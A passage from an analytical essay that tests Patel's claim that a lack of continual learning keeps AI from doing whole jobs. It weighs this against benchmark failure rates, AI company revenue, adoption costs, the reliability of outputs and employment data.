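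Even so, most of the failures come from the last three rows. This is evidence against a strong form of Patel's diagnosis, that a lack of learning is already the main thing keeping AI from doing whole jobs. His claim that jobs require learning could still be right, since the first row is nearly empty mainly because the researchers supplied the local knowledge or chose work that didn't need it. *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work in this respect, but its series of assignments are short.

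On-the-job learning could also fix failures in the last three rows, even though a lack of it didn't cause them. A freelancer who sends a client a corrupted file will probably open the next one before she sends it. An agent that learned as well as she does would correct many of its careless errors, and might find out which programs it uses badly. Better training before release could fix many of these failures too, as the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% suggests.

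### Slow adoption and modest revenue

Patel also argues from AI companies' revenue, rather than from any one test, that models are less capable than people. If they were as capable, he says in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He puts knowledge workers' wages at tens of trillions and says AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude lower. He rejects the common explanation that businesses are simply slow to adopt new technology. Skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, he says, and an AI worker should fit in even faster because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. He adds that employers take a risk with each person they hire, whereas every copy of a proven model is the same.

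That was an exaggeration even then. Four orders of magnitude below $20 trillion is $2 billion, and OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, and it has narrowed a lot since. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). If both reports are right, the companies' combined revenue was about $135 billion a year, or roughly 1/150 of $20 trillion.

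Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. These two companies seem to have reached much of that revenue by 2026, with products that learn mostly through stored notes, if at all. So a lack of on-the-job learning apparently wasn't the only thing that kept revenue low in 2025.

Revenue can also be low because AI is cheap. If AI did all $20 trillion of knowledge work at a twentieth of the price, its makers would earn $1 trillion, and competition might push the price lower. Patel is right that revenue of $135 billion is far below what one would expect if AI could replace most knowledge workers, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much ability is missing.

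The growth doesn't prove that slow adoption was the problem either. Companies may have been catching up with what the models of 2025 could already do, or buying the better models of 2026. Developers replace their models so often that nobody can see how far use of an unchanged model would have spread.

The two explanations also overlap. Dataconomy, reporting on an Anthropic Economic Index, says that companies must invest in well-organised data about their own business before AI can do complex work such as legal analysis. This preparation can delay adoption, but it is needed partly because AI lacks an ability that a new lawyer has. She can start work without her firm reorganising its files, because she can ask colleagues and learn which documents matter. The missing ability in this case is close to the one Patel has in mind.

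Employers may also hold back because the work is unreliable and expensive to check. If Fable 5 spent its maximum budget of $150 on every freelance project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average price of $633 for a professional's work. A client could lower that cost by giving it only the kinds of project it is good at, but would still have to check the results. Software can't yet do this checking well. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people approved 6.3%.

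This also weakens Patel's comparison with hiring. Every copy of Fable 5 may be the same, but one copy can do excellent work on one project and fail the next, so a client who has tested the model still can't trust each piece of its work. Slow adoption may well be a sign that something is missing, as Patel says, but it can't show whether that is learning or reliability.

### Why employment figures can't settle it

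If AI could do whole jobs, we might expect employment to change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 broad indicators, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence that AI is transforming the economy. The lab also reports that employment trends across occupations are correlated with how much people use AI to automate work, but not with how much they use it as an assistant. This suggests that automation is affecting some workers, though the correlation could have other causes.

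National employment totals can hide large changes. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample in late 2022. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and nobody else did, total employment would fall by only 1.5%, which a change in interest rates or consumer demand could easily mask. Employment can also stay steady in an occupation even after AI has mastered it, if lower prices increase demand or the law requires a person to approve the work.

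A large fall in employment would not show that AI had learned to do whole jobs either, because an office can cut staff when software takes over only part of each job.
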